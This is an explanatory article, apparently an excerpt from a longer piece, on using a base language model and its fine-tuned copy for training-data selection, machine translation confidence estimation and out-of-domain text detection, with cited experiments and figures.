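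With Zhang and colleagues' roles, the outcome depends on how much the domain's text gained. A score of 0.1 is clearly low if that gain averages 1.0 nats per token, but if it averages 0.2, the notation may be hard to distinguish from ordinary domain text. Very small probabilities can also produce large differences that mean little. A token whose probability is one in a million under the base model and one in 100,000 under the adapted model adds 2.3 nats, as much as "parties" did in the contract phrase. Zhang and colleagues suspect that unnatural text of this general kind, such as deliberate misspellings, weakened their method on some spam. The base model's perplexity would reveal the problem in the chemical example, but the subtraction discards it.

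The average difference on text from a domain cannot exceed KL(domain, base), because a KL divergence cannot be negative. If the base model already predicts the domain almost as well as possible, fine-tuning can barely improve its predictions.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of general text. In some runs, they replaced up to 5% of that text with one kind of specialised text (music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs). They then fine-tuned the models on the same specialised text. Models already trained on some of this text started fine-tuning with a lower loss on it and needed less adaptation. They measured the benefit of fine-tuning as the fall in loss on held-out specialised text, which equals the average log-probability difference on that text.

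The training data of public models also includes plenty of specialised text. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) reports nearly flat loss curves for language models trained further on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It attributes the small gain to the models' existing general language ability, which left mainly terminology and phrasing to refine.

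Earlier exposure may even affect the difference between the two models on individual documents within one domain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 100 texts about events added to Wikipedia after a cut-off date. The model's perplexity fell on other texts about recent events but hardly changed on texts it had probably seen in pretraining. Using this change instead of plain perplexity to tell the two groups apart raised the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.92. Some of this effect may come from the texts' dates rather than from exposure, since the fine-tuning texts and the unseen test texts were all recent. On the Pile, a large mixed collection, the same technique raised another model's average AUROC only from 0.503 to 0.625.

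With the roles Zhang and colleagues assign to the two models, the domain's own text scores close to zero if the base model already predicts it well. This causes false alarms or missed detections, depending on the threshold. A public document that the base model predicts well could look out of domain for the same reason. A base model that covers more kinds of text is thus a better proxy for general language but may leave a smaller gain to measure.

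With Chelba and colleagues' roles, a small gain is reassuring only if the base model was trained on the same text as the deployed system. If developers use a general large language model as the base for convenience, its training data may include thousands of cardiology reports that are missing from a translation system's training data. Adapting the base model to cardiology would then bring little gain, and the developers might wrongly conclude that cardiology reports resemble the text the translation system was trained on.

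The identity applies to the models as they are, not as they would be with ideal training. If the copy has seen only a few examples, it stays close to the base model, and the difference is small however unusual the new text is. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the loss after fine-tuning as an irreducible part plus a part that shrinks as a power of the amount of data, so the loss falls quickly at first and then levels off. A small difference could therefore mean that there was little to learn, or that training stopped before the loss levelled off.

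Training repeatedly on the same few examples is not a remedy. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, loss on new text from the domain began to rise after about five passes through the specialised data, even though each collection contained about 300 million tokens. After that point, the adapted model increasingly fitted the particular texts it had seen and lost some of its advantage on other texts from the same domain.

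When the models have the roles Chelba and colleagues gave them, too little adaptation hides real mismatch. Their adapted copy learned from 12,000 sentences, so its small improvement in perplexity is weaker evidence of a match than the same improvement from millions of sentences would be. When the models have the roles Zhang and colleagues gave them, too little adaptation leaves domain text and foreign text with similar scores near zero, and the AUROC moves towards 0.5. Developers can check for this by adapting several copies on increasing amounts of text and measuring each copy's improvement on held-out text. If the improvement is still growing at the largest amount, the small difference between the models may be due to a shortage of data.

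## How was the comparison first used to select training data?

Developers who need a language model for one domain often have a little text from that domain and a huge general collection that includes some similar text. To select the similar text, Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, used two language models, one for each kind of text. They scored each sentence in the general collection by comparing the two models' results and kept the sentences with the best scores. Later researchers replaced the two separate models with a base model and a fine-tuned copy of it.

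### Moore and Lewis's method

Earlier researchers had kept the sentences with the lowest perplexity under an in-domain model. Moore and Lewis trained a second model on a random sample of the general collection and scored each sentence by its cross-entropy under the in-domain model minus its cross-entropy under the second model. This score, called the cross-entropy difference, is the average log-probability difference with the sign reversed, so the best sentences have the lowest scores. The developer keeps every sentence that scores below a cutoff.

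Their argument for subtracting assumes that the general collection contains some in-domain sentences that nobody has labelled. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a sentence s is one of them is:

chance = in-domain(s) ÷ general(s) × share of in-domain sentences in the collection

Here in-domain(s) and general(s) are the sentence's probabilities under the two models. If 2% of the collection is in-domain and a sentence is 20 times as probable under the in-domain model as under the general one, the chance that it is in-domain is 40%. Scoring by the in-domain model alone leaves out the division by general(s), so it also rewards sentences that are common everywhere. The true in-domain share is unknown, but it is the same for every sentence, so it doesn't affect the ranking. It would matter for deciding whether a particular sentence belongs to the domain, but Moore and Lewis write, "We don't care about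 classification accuracy". They cared only about the quality of the resulting language model.

They also had a practical reason to use the average difference per word instead of the sum. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the summed log-probability difference had a correlation of −0.92 with sentence length, compared with 0.04 for the average. Most general sentences fit the general model better, so each extra word tends to lower the sum, and very short sentences fill the top of the ranking. Selecting by the sum was not significantly better than selecting at random.

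In the main experiment, the in-domain text was ten years of European Parliament proceedings (48 million tokens), and the general collection was Gigaword, 3.4 billion tokens of English news. Both scoring models were n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. Moore and Lewis gave them the same vocabulary and similar amounts of training text to make their scores comparable. They then trained new models on selections of different sizes and measured perplexity on 2,000 sentences from later Parliament proceedings.

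| Selection method | Share of Gigaword kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 135 |
| In-domain perplexity alone | 36% | 124 |
| Effect of removing the sentence (Klakow, 2000) | 21% | 111 |
| Cross-entropy difference | under 7% | 101 |

The table shows the best result for each method. Random selections always had higher perplexity than the full collection. Moore and Lewis chose the best cutoffs using the same test sentences, which makes every method look slightly better than it is, but the gaps between methods are large.

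### Selecting translation data

*Domain Adaptation via Pseudo In-Domain Data Selection* (Axelrod, He and Gao, 2011) applied the method to machine translation, which Moore and Lewis had not tested. Translation systems are trained on sentence pairs, so Axelrod et al. calculated the cross-entropy difference separately for the source sentence and its translation and added the two. This bilingual cross-entropy difference requires four models, two for each language.

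Their in-domain text was about 30,000 pairs of Chinese and English sentences from travel conversations, and their general collection had 12 million pairs. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output's wording matches human translations. A system trained on the whole general collection scored 40.51, and one trained only on the in-domain pairs scored 37.17. The table shows the scores of systems trained only on selected pairs.

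| Pairs selected | Source perplexity alone | Source difference | Bilingual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 40.66 | 40.08 | 42.31 |
| 70,000 | 42.19 | 39.07 | 42.29 |
| 150,000 | 41.65 | 40.17 | 42.22 |

The bilingual difference gained about 1.8 points over the full collection with as little as 0.3% of the data. The source-side difference alone did worse than plain perplexity, even though language models trained on its selections predicted in-domain text better. The test set had only 504 sentences, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. In 2012, *Applications of Data Selection via Cross-Entropy Difference for Real-World Statistical Machine Translation*, by Axelrod, Li and Lewis, found little difference between one-sided and bilingual scores in much larger systems, but it calculated the one-sided score on English, not Chinese. Adding models trained on the best 10% of the data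 improved travel translations by between 0.1 points (English to Czech) and 1.4 points (Czech to English).

The selected sentences were useful but didn't really belong to the domain. In the 2011 experiments, a language model trained on the best selection had a perplexity of 76.8 on in-domain text, compared with 36.96 for a model trained on actual in-domain text. Axelrod and colleagues therefore call the selections "pseudo in-domain". Some sentences will always rank highest, even if the collection contains no text from the domain.

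### Two ends of one scale

Axelrod (2017), in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, later criticised the method for treating the two corpora as opposite ends of a single scale. In theory, if both come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero and there is no ranking. In practice, models trained on different samples never agree exactly, so the ranking would reflect random differences between the samples. Santamaría and Axelrod (2019), in *Data Selection with Cluster-Based Language Difference Models and Cynical Selection*, add that the same sentence can occur in both corpora. The general collection is just text that nobody has assessed yet, rather than the opposite of the domain.

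For detecting mismatch, Chelba and colleagues' method should give zeros everywhere when the new text is like the training text, but Zhang and colleagues' method cannot use that result. A single scale also cannot distinguish a third kind of text, such as the chemical notation in the earlier example, which differed about equally from both models' training data.

Axelrod also points out that the scores are relative to the two models and lose their meaning if either one changes. This is a minor nuisance in data selection, because a developer can rescore and re-sort the collection. In a detector, an operator who replaces either model also has to find a new threshold.

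Axelrod's alternative, cynical selection, builds the training set one sentence at a time. It adds the sentence that most improves a simple model's predictions of the in-domain text, given the sentences already selected, and stops when adding more no longer helps. Santamaría and Axelrod compared the two methods on 17.6 million German–English sentence pairs, with TED talks as the domain. With two million sentences selected on the German side, the perplexity of the talks was 193 for cynical selection and 289 for Moore and Lewis's method. The translation gains were much smaller (27.85 BLEU compared with 27.50). Cynical selection can't directly replace a detector, because a sentence's score depends on the sentences selected before it.

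The same experiment showed that averaging had not fully removed the bias towards short sentences. The mean sentence length was 19 words in the talks and 14 in the general collection, but the sentences chosen by cross-entropy difference had a mean length shorter than both.

### From two models to a model and its copy

*Dynamic Data Selection for Neural Machine Translation* (van der Wees, Bisazza and Monz, 2017) replaced the n-gram models with two neural networks, one for in-domain text and one for general text. The resulting selections improved translation by 0.4 BLEU on average. Selection helped neural translation systems less than older ones, and training on a fixed selection clearly beat training on all the data in only one of four domains. Starting with a large share of the ranked data and gradually narrowing it to the highest-ranked pairs worked better, with gains of up to 3.1 BLEU over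 training on all the data.

The idea of using a fine-tuned copy came from work on a different problem. In *Denoising Neural Machine Translation Training with Trusted Data and Online Data Selection*, Wang, Watanabe, Chelba and colleagues (2018) wanted to find bad translations among about 300 million English–French sentence pairs from the web. They had only 5,500 trusted pairs, too few to train a translation model from scratch, so they trained a model on the noisy data and fine-tuned a copy on the trusted pairs. They treated the pairs whose probability rose the most after fine-tuning as the cleanest.

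Their example of noise is a Chinese question that asks only where the bus stop is, paired with the English "Where is the bus stop? For bus 81." A translation model gives "81" a low probability, but it might also give a low probability to a correct translation that is hard to predict. Comparing the model with its slightly cleaner copy helps tell the two cases apart.

Training on progressively cleaner data raised BLEU on news from 31.6 to 35.2, while fine-tuning the noisy model on the trusted sentence pairs reached 34.0. Wang and colleagues also tried scoring the data with a pair of plain language models. Fine-tuning the noisy model on the best 20% of the data by that pair's scores gave 31.8, compared with 34.3 when the translation models did the scoring. Plain language models score the source and target sentences separately, so their scores don't reflect whether one translates the other. Such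 a pair can detect unfamiliar text but may miss a mistranslation in familiar language.

In *On the Complementarity of Data Selection and Fine Tuning for Domain Adaptation*, Iter and Grangier (2021) rank text by the fine-tuned model's log-likelihood minus the original model's, and call this contrastive data selection. When the aim is to adapt a language model, that model can serve as the original, and a few steps of fine-tuning produce the other. They found that the fine-tuned model overfits the small sample it learns from, so the text it selects can resemble that sample more than the domain as a whole. In English–German translation, selection followed by fine-tuning reached 27.27 BLEU, compared with 26.89 without selection and 27.78 when a classifier based on the language model BERT chose the data.

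*The Trade-offs of Domain Adaptation for Neural Language Models*, a companion paper by Grangier and Iter (2021), shows that after a single small training step, the log-probability difference approximates how much training on a text would improve predictions of the sample. This gives developers a reason, independent of Bayes' rule, to select texts by that difference.

### Selection by loss difference today

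Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, build on the same symmetry. They fine-tune a model briefly on a small target sample and measure how much the loss on each candidate changes. This avoids having to train on each candidate separately to test how much it helps. In tests with Llama-3-8B, they used 1,024 target examples to choose from a pool of about 37,000. In most cases, the selected examples led to a lower loss on the target than those chosen by competing methods. Short examples were again overrepresented, which they attribute to averages over fewer tokens having greater variance, so they divided the pool into ten groups by length and selected the same number from each.

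Other researchers use the difference to select pretraining text or individual tokens. *CoLoR-Filter* (2024) selects pretraining text by how much lower its loss is under a fine-tuned copy of a small model than under the original. The selections still improved when it kept only one in 64 candidates, and they also worked for larger models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. *ssToken* (2025) describes methods that rank tokens by "excess loss", the amount by which a model's loss exceeds that of a further-trained copy, and train only on a fixed share of them. The extra training needed to make that copy is a common complaint, and *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) avoids it by putting examples in the model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it.

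The October 2026 survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* still lists signals from the target model or a smaller stand-in as a main branch of data selection. Filtering may matter less as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), unfiltered web text gave the lowest loss for a billion-parameter model, but filtered text was better for the smallest model. The experiments tested standard quality filters, not loss differences.

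### A ranking is not a threshold

Selection ranks texts against one another, while a detector has to classify each input as it arrives. Suppose a developer keeps the 50,000 best-scoring sentences out of a million. If a change to one model raises every score by 0.5, the selection stays the same, but a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would change its classification of every input that used to score between −0.2 and 0.3.

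A pair that selects training data well can still be a poor classifier. In Iter and Grangier's English–German experiment, training on the contrastive selection raised BLEU from 23.71 to 26.77 before any final fine-tuning. The same pair classified only 66.94% of new examples correctly, compared with 93.51% for BERT. One likely reason is that translation models score the translation given the source sentence, and Grangier and Iter note that such a score ignores differences between the source texts. A pair of plain language models, which score the text itself, classified 91.65% of examples correctly, though telling Yelp reviews from news sentences is probably easy.

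## Did a contrastive pair help to judge machine translations?

A contrastive pair did not help Chelba and colleagues predict which of a Google system's English–Spanish translations were good. By their measurements, though, the sentences closely resembled the system's training text, so there was little mismatch for the pair to detect. They also gave the log-probability difference to a classifier along with many other measurements, and the classifier learned from human judgments how to weigh them, whereas the researchers who selected training data ranked sentences by the difference itself.

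### Source-side language models before 2020

Translation researchers had long scored source sentences with a single language model. Quirk (2004), in *Training a Sentence-Level Machine Translation Confidence Measure*, reasoned that sentences less like the training text are probably harder to translate. Quirk therefore measured each sentence's perplexity under a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. Other measurements included the sentence's length and whether a parser could analyse it. The best classifier, trained on 350 human-graded translations, identified good translations with an AUROC of 0.83. Quirk did not report how much perplexity contributed to this result.

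*QuEst* (Specia, Shah and colleagues, 2013) is a toolkit for predicting translation quality. One of its measurements is the source sentence's probability under a language model trained on the source side of the translation system's training text. Chelba and colleagues' base model works the same way. Across nine datasets, the language-model scores of the source and the translation were among the most useful measurements.

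Neural language models also helped. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Machine Translation Quality Estimation with Neural Network Features*, added the cross-entropy of the source and of the translation to a quality predictor. The correlation between its predictions and the amount of editing the translations needed rose from 0.502 to 0.539 for English–German and from 0.504 to 0.554 for German–English. They added both scores at once, so the source score's share of the gain is unknown.

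A single model's score depends on both a sentence's domain and its difficulty. This matters less for predicting translation quality than for detecting mismatch, because a difficult sentence may be translated badly whatever its domain. But the operator can't tell from the score whether the system needs training text from a new domain or the sentence was just hard. Chelba and colleagues added a second model to measure the domain separately, and called the result a contrastive language model.

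### A yes-or-no judgment of each translation

Chelba and colleagues wanted to predict whether a translation was good as it stood, a task known as confidence estimation. A predicted probability of 0.5 means that the translation is as likely to be good as not, rather than that it is mediocre. Such predictions could warn readers who don't know the source language that a translation may be bad, or show an editor which half or third of a thousand translations probably need no work.

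The translation system had about 330 million parameters and was trained on about 2 billion sentences mined from the web. Chelba and colleagues sampled 14,400 English sentences from web pages that Chrome users had asked Google to translate. They used 12,000 to train the classifier, 1,200 to tune it and 1,200 to test it. Each translation in the training set was labelled by one annotator. Each of the other translations was labelled by three, and the researchers used the majority label.

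Two groups of annotators judged the same translations. The non-experts were native Spanish speakers proficient in English, and the experts were professional translators. Both groups were told to label a translation "good" only if it was perfect, and "needs work" if it read awkwardly or its correct meaning depended on missing context.

The experts accepted 59.0% of the test translations, while the non-experts accepted 88.7%. In a smaller trial with 180 English sentences translated into German, the experts accepted 56.7% and the non-experts 97.8%. Annotators within each pool also disagreed often. Chelba and colleagues estimated that a single non-expert mislabeled about 9% of the Spanish translations, which would make about 1,100 of the 12,000 training labels wrong.

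### From two language models to one prediction

Chelba and colleagues trained the base model, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), on the English side of the translation system's training text. An LSTM is a neural network that processes text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. They then trained a copy of the base model further on the English sentences in the classifier's training set. Both models used the translation system's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

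For every token of a sentence, each model supplies the internal vector from which it computes its prediction, plus five numbers. These are:

- whether the actual token was the one the model ranked first
- how far the actual token's log-probability fell below that of the top-ranked token
- the model's raw scores for the top-ranked token and for the actual token, before their conversion into probabilities (two numbers)
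- the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

Two more numbers come from comparing the models. One is whether both models ranked the same token first, and the other is the difference between their log-probabilities for the actual token. Suppose the models have reached the last word of "Add to basket". The probabilities in this example are invented.

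| | Base model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Token ranked first | "the" (0.30) | "the" (0.20) |
| Probability of "basket" | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Log-probability of "basket" below the top token's | 2.71 | 0.92 |

Both models ranked the same token first, and it was not "basket". Further training on web pages quadrupled the probability of "basket" from 0.02 to 0.08, so the log-probability difference is ln(4), or 1.39.

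Another LSTM processes these measurements in both directions along the sentence and condenses them into a fixed-length vector. The classifier combines this vector with a similar one from the translation system and outputs the probability that the translation is good.

This design retains information that an average would lose, such as a single strange term in an otherwise ordinary sentence. It also keeps each model's scores, so the classifier can still use the information about difficulty that subtraction removes. The drawback is that the classifier has to learn from 12,000 noisy labels how to interpret thousands of numbers per sentence.

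### Was the new text really in-domain?

The base model had a perplexity of 41 on held-out text matched to its training data and 53 on the development sentences from web pages. The adapted model's perplexity on those same sentences was 51. In nats per token:

rise from the matched text to the web sentences = ln(53 ÷ 41) = 0.257

gain from adaptation = ln(53 ÷ 51) = 0.038

The gain is about 15% of the rise. Over a sentence of 20 tokens, it totals 0.77 nats, so a typical sentence is only about twice as probable under the adapted model as under the base model.

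Chelba and colleagues concluded from the small gain that the web sentences were in-domain for the translation system. They therefore expected the pair to add nothing to the classifier.

However, the rise from 41 to 53 has two possible explanations. The web sentences may have had higher entropy, for example because they contained more names, numbers and fragments without context. No amount of adaptation would make such text easier to predict, and Chelba and colleagues' conclusion would still hold. Alternatively, the base model may really have been further from the web sentences than from the matched text, in which case the copy failed to learn most of the difference, perhaps because 12,000 sentences were too few.

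Small samples can change a model noticeably, as the 5,500 trusted sentence pairs did in the 2018 denoising experiments. If the 12,000 sentences had all come from one unfamiliar field, such as hospital letters, the copy would probably have improved clearly. But a random sample of web pages covers many fields. If 1% of the sentences were medical, the copy had 120 of them to learn from.

The conclusion that the text was in-domain therefore seems reasonable for the sample as a whole, but parts of the sample could still be unfamiliar. An average gain of 0.038 nats would also result if 2% of the tokens gained 1.9 nats each and the rest gained nothing. Chelba and colleagues report no control experiment to show how much improvement to expect from text outside the domain. They could have trained another copy on 12,000 sentences from a field known to differ from the training text, then measured how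 far the perplexity fell on new sentences from that field.

### The effect on recall

Chelba and colleagues evaluated the classifier by its recall at a fixed precision. Precision is the share of the classifier's "good" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of all good translations that it labels good. Labelling every translation good would give a precision of 0.887 on the non-experts' test labels, so the researchers required 0.95. With the experts' labels, they had to lower this to 0.90 to get any useful recall.

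The baseline classifier used only information from the translation system. The table shows its recall and the effect of adding other measurements.

| Measurements | Non-expert, development | Non-expert, test | Expert, development | Expert, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation's log-probability only | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Baseline + base language model | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
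| Baseline + contrastive pair | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Baseline + Monte Carlo dropout | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

(Monte Carlo dropout means running the translation system several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its probabilities vary.)

With both sets of labels, the pair raised recall on the development data but lowered it on the test data. The test results deserve more weight, because Chelba and colleagues used the development data to decide when to stop training. On the test data with the non-experts' labels, recall fell from 0.57 to 0.45, so the classifier recognised about 130 fewer of the roughly 1,060 good translations.

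Adding the adapted model to the base model did not improve test recall. With the non-experts' labels, recall was 0.45 for both the pair and the base model alone. With the experts' labels, it was slightly lower for the pair (0.18 compared with 0.20).

However, none of these differences is reliable. The simplest classifier in the table had a recall of 0.06 on one set of 1,200 sentences and 0.42 on another set from the same source. Recall at high precision is unstable because a precision of 0.95 allows only one bad translation for every nineteen good ones, so a few bad translations near the top of the ranking can change the result by several percentage points. Chelba and colleagues also question the reliability of their own test figures for the non-experts' labels.

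Chelba and colleagues trained the adapted model and the classifier on the same 12,000 sentences, which may also have put the pair at a disadvantage. If the adapted model partly memorised those sentences, the log-probability differences would have been larger on them than on new ones, and the classifier would have been trained on values that rarely occurred in the test. They do not report the adapted model's perplexity on its training sentences, so the size of this effect is unknown. They could have avoided it by adapting the model on one half of the sentences and training the classifier on the other, though this would have left only 6,000 sentences for each.

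### Why this was not a test of mismatch detection

Even a perfect mismatch detector could have improved the predictions only a little if nearly all the sentences were in-domain. Suppose 1% of the 1,200 test sentences came from an unfamiliar domain, and the system translated all of them badly. The detector would find those 12 translations, but the non-experts rejected about 136. The other 124 or so would have gone wrong for reasons unrelated to domain, such as an ambiguous word or missing context.

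Under these conditions, a good detector and a useless one would both likely produce a null result. To tell them apart, researchers need sentences that differ from the training text by varying amounts, including some from domains where translation gets much worse, as it did in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. Chelba and colleagues left out-of-domain data to future work.

An earlier experiment had run into the same limitation. *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Dong, Quirk and Lapata, 2018), which Chelba and colleagues describe as the work closest to their own, predicted when a system that turns English into computer code would make mistakes. The inputs included requests such as "turn android phone to full volume at 7am monday to friday". Two of its measurements described how well the training data covered an input, using the input's probability under a language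 model of the training text and the number of unknown words it contained.

Confidence scores based on the full set of measurements correlated with accuracy at 0.625 on one dataset and 0.793 on another. Without the two coverage measurements, the correlations fell only to 0.610 and 0.787. Dong and colleagues think the drop was small because most of the examples were in-domain. The language model's score alone correlated with accuracy at 0.30 and 0.32. Some of that correlation may reflect length, since they used the probability of the whole input, which is lower for longer inputs.

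### Quality estimation since 2020

Since 2020, other research on judging translations has mostly used different signals. A few months before Chelba and colleagues' paper, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) used the translation system's own uncertainty, which requires no extra models or training, in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*. Their scores agreed with human judgments about as well as those of the best trained predictors.

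In *Beyond Glass-Box Features*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2021) directly measured what share of each source sentence's word sequences occurred in the translation system's training text, and added this measure to a quality predictor. The predictor's correlation with human scores rose from 0.637 to 0.665 for Sinhala–English and from 0.749 to 0.786 for Nepali–English, two language pairs with little training data. It did not improve for English–German or English–Chinese, which have plenty of training data.

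That pattern may mean only that the Sinhala and Nepali pairs had more room for improvement, since the translation system's output probabilities brought similar gains for them without directly comparing anything with the training text. The pattern would also make sense if unfamiliar input were a problem mainly for systems with little training data.

A general language model contributes little to predicting translation quality from the source sentence alone. In *PreQuEL*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2022) tried the perplexity of English sentences under GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its correlation with human scores was only 0.06, while sentence length reached 0.135 for English–German. GPT-2 was not trained on the translation system's data, so its perplexity could not show whether a sentence was unfamiliar to that system. A model trained to predict quality from the source reached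 0.336, not far below the 0.381 of a comparable predictor that also had the translation.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found a limitation of all source-side methods. Human scores for the German and Chinese translations of the same English sentences correlated at only 0.08, so a sentence that is hard to translate into one language may be easy to translate into another. Two translation systems trained on the same English text would share a source-side pair, which would give each sentence the same score for both target languages.

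*Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) tested how well source-side methods rank source texts by the quality of their translations in 11 language directions, but it included no source-side language model, single or paired. The best method, a model trained on past human quality scores, had an average rank correlation of 0.182. Text length reached 0.121 and GPT-4o at most 0.080, while word rarity did not help (−0.040). These figures look low partly because even the best possible score based only on the source text would reach just 0.224.

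Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, tested twelve measures of source difficulty on about 6,000 English sentences, each with nine French translations, some of them from large language models. They did not test a contrastive pair either. The most consistent predictor of how much editing a translation needed was the average improbability of a small translation model's own output, but its rank correlation was only 0.14 to 0.16 for most systems. Predictors that examine the translation itself did better, though they were less accurate for the strongest large language model, DeepSeek-R1. One had a rank correlation with a standard automatic quality score of 0.53 for an older translation system but only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

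Researchers now also find domain mismatch in the quality predictors themselves. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) addresses it by training the predictor further on a small amount of text from the new domain. For translations by large language models, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) compares several measures of the model's own confidence, including confidence expressed in words, with errors marked by human annotators. Chelba and colleagues' version of the pair would be hard to build for large language models because developers rarely publish the training text.

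## How well do a base model and its fine-tuned copy detect out-of-domain text?

A large language model and its fine-tuned copy can separate newsgroup posts from film reviews almost perfectly, and they do nearly as well on some collections of short requests to a digital assistant. They do much worse when the out-of-domain text shares the domain's style and differs mainly in topic. In a test with news articles, the AUROC was only 0.73 to 0.82. On spam text messages, the score from the pair did worse than the likelihood from a single model.

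These experiments used text known to come from outside the domain, whereas Chelba and colleagues had almost no unfamiliar text in their test. Most of the results come from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which followed two attempts with much smaller models.

### Two forerunners

A digital assistant sorts requests by intent, such as setting an alarm or asking for a forecast, and needs to recognise requests that match none of its intents. In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) applied Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio to this problem. They believed they were the first to use it on natural language.

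Gangal and colleagues built a test set called ROSTD by having annotators write about 4,600 English sentences that fall outside an existing collection of requests about alarms, reminders and the weather. Examples are "fix a pot of coffee" and "What color goes well with navy blue?" Two other annotators checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. Researchers had usually taken the easier route of leaving some intents out of the training data and treating requests with those intents as out-of-domain. Gangal and colleagues also did this with SNIPS, a collection of requests with seven intents.

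Their domain model was an LSTM trained on ordinary requests. The background model was a second LSTM, trained on the same requests after a program had randomly replaced about half of the words. They tried three ways of choosing the replacement words. The table shows the AUROC, with the false positive rate at 95% detection in brackets.

| How the program chose replacement words | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
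| No background model (plain likelihood) | 0.954 (19%) | 0.817 (55%) |
| All words equally likely | 0.947 (37%) | 0.900 (45%) |
| In proportion to frequency | 0.936 (42%) | 0.940 (27%) |
| In proportion to the square root of frequency | 0.964 (20%) | 0.927 (35%) |

On SNIPS, all three ratios clearly beat plain likelihood. On ROSTD, only one had a higher AUROC than plain likelihood, and even that one had a slightly higher false positive rate. Gangal and colleagues write that the ratios always outperform likelihood alone, which is true of two other measures in their results but not of AUROC or false positive rate.

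The background model may explain the weak results on ROSTD. A model trained on half-scrambled requests poorly represents out-of-domain sentences that people wrote in normal English. Gangal and colleagues got their best results by improving the domain model, which they had estimate a sentence's probability under each intent and add these up, weighted by how common each intent is. With the best background model, this raised the AUROC on ROSTD to 0.982 and cut the false positive rate to 7%, but it requires training data with intent labels.

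A general pretrained model should represent normal English better than a model trained on scrambled requests. In *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 and a fine-tuned copy as a baseline for their own method, which relies on contrastive learning and performed better. (Contrastive learning trains a model to represent similar texts similarly, and is unrelated to contrastive pairs.) Zhang and colleagues attribute the pair's worse performance to GPT-2, which is very small by today's standards and was trained on much less text, so they repeated the comparison with larger models.

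### Newsgroup posts against everything else

Zhang and colleagues used Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion. For most domains, they fine-tuned a copy with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training typically took 10 to 20 passes through the data, and they kept the version with the lowest loss on evaluation data, which limits memorisation. They used no class labels and, except in one part of the spam experiments, no out-of-domain text. Their score is the base model's probability for the input divided by the fine-tuned copy's, so a high score indicates out-of-domain input. They say the method takes three lines of code.

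In the first experiment, the domain was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups, and the out-of-domain texts came from seven other collections. The table shows the AUROC of the smaller Llama model on six of them. The third column shows what the likelihood detector's AUROC would be if it flagged high-likelihood texts instead of low-likelihood ones.

| Foreign text | Likelihood | Likelihood, reversed | Ratio |
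|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.008 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Multi30K (image captions) | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| NewsCategory (news headlines) | 0.014 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.020 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| RTE (sentence pairs) | 0.063 | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 0.245 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.008 means that a sentence from SST-2 had a higher likelihood than a newsgroup post in more than 99% of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the likelihood paradox in images and attribute it to the posts' much greater length, which lowers their total probability.

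They take the result as a reason to use the ratio, but its perfect score on SST-2 is less impressive than the contrast between 0.008 and 1.000 suggests. Likelihood also separated the two collections very well, only in the wrong direction. Reversing the rule would give 0.992, and since likelihood mostly reflects length here, flagging short texts would probably work about as well.

Length may even account for much of the ratio's own success. The formula divides the probabilities of whole texts, and Zhang and colleagues mention no correction for length. Their likelihood results also suggest that they used total likelihoods rather than per-token averages. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, so a detector that used averages would probably have classified the short sentences as out-of-domain.

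Suppose fine-tuning raises the log-probability of every token by 0.2 nats, in both newsgroup posts and film reviews. A 300-token post then gains 60 nats in total, and a 25-token review sentence gains 5. The total gain separates the two perfectly because their lengths differ, even though the fine-tuned model has learned nothing that distinguishes posts from reviews. The average gain per token is 0.2 nats for both, so it would give an AUROC of 0.5.

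The IMDB reviews are a better test because they are full reviews instead of single sentences. They usually had a lower likelihood than the posts, so they probably didn't stand out by being short. The ratio still had an AUROC of 1.000, and at the threshold that caught 95% of the reviews, it flagged only 0.1% of the posts. The adapted model must have learned something about the posts themselves, though not necessarily their subject matter. Newsgroup posts often contain quoted replies, e-mail addresses and signatures, which become much easier to predict after fine-tuning and rarely occur in film reviews.

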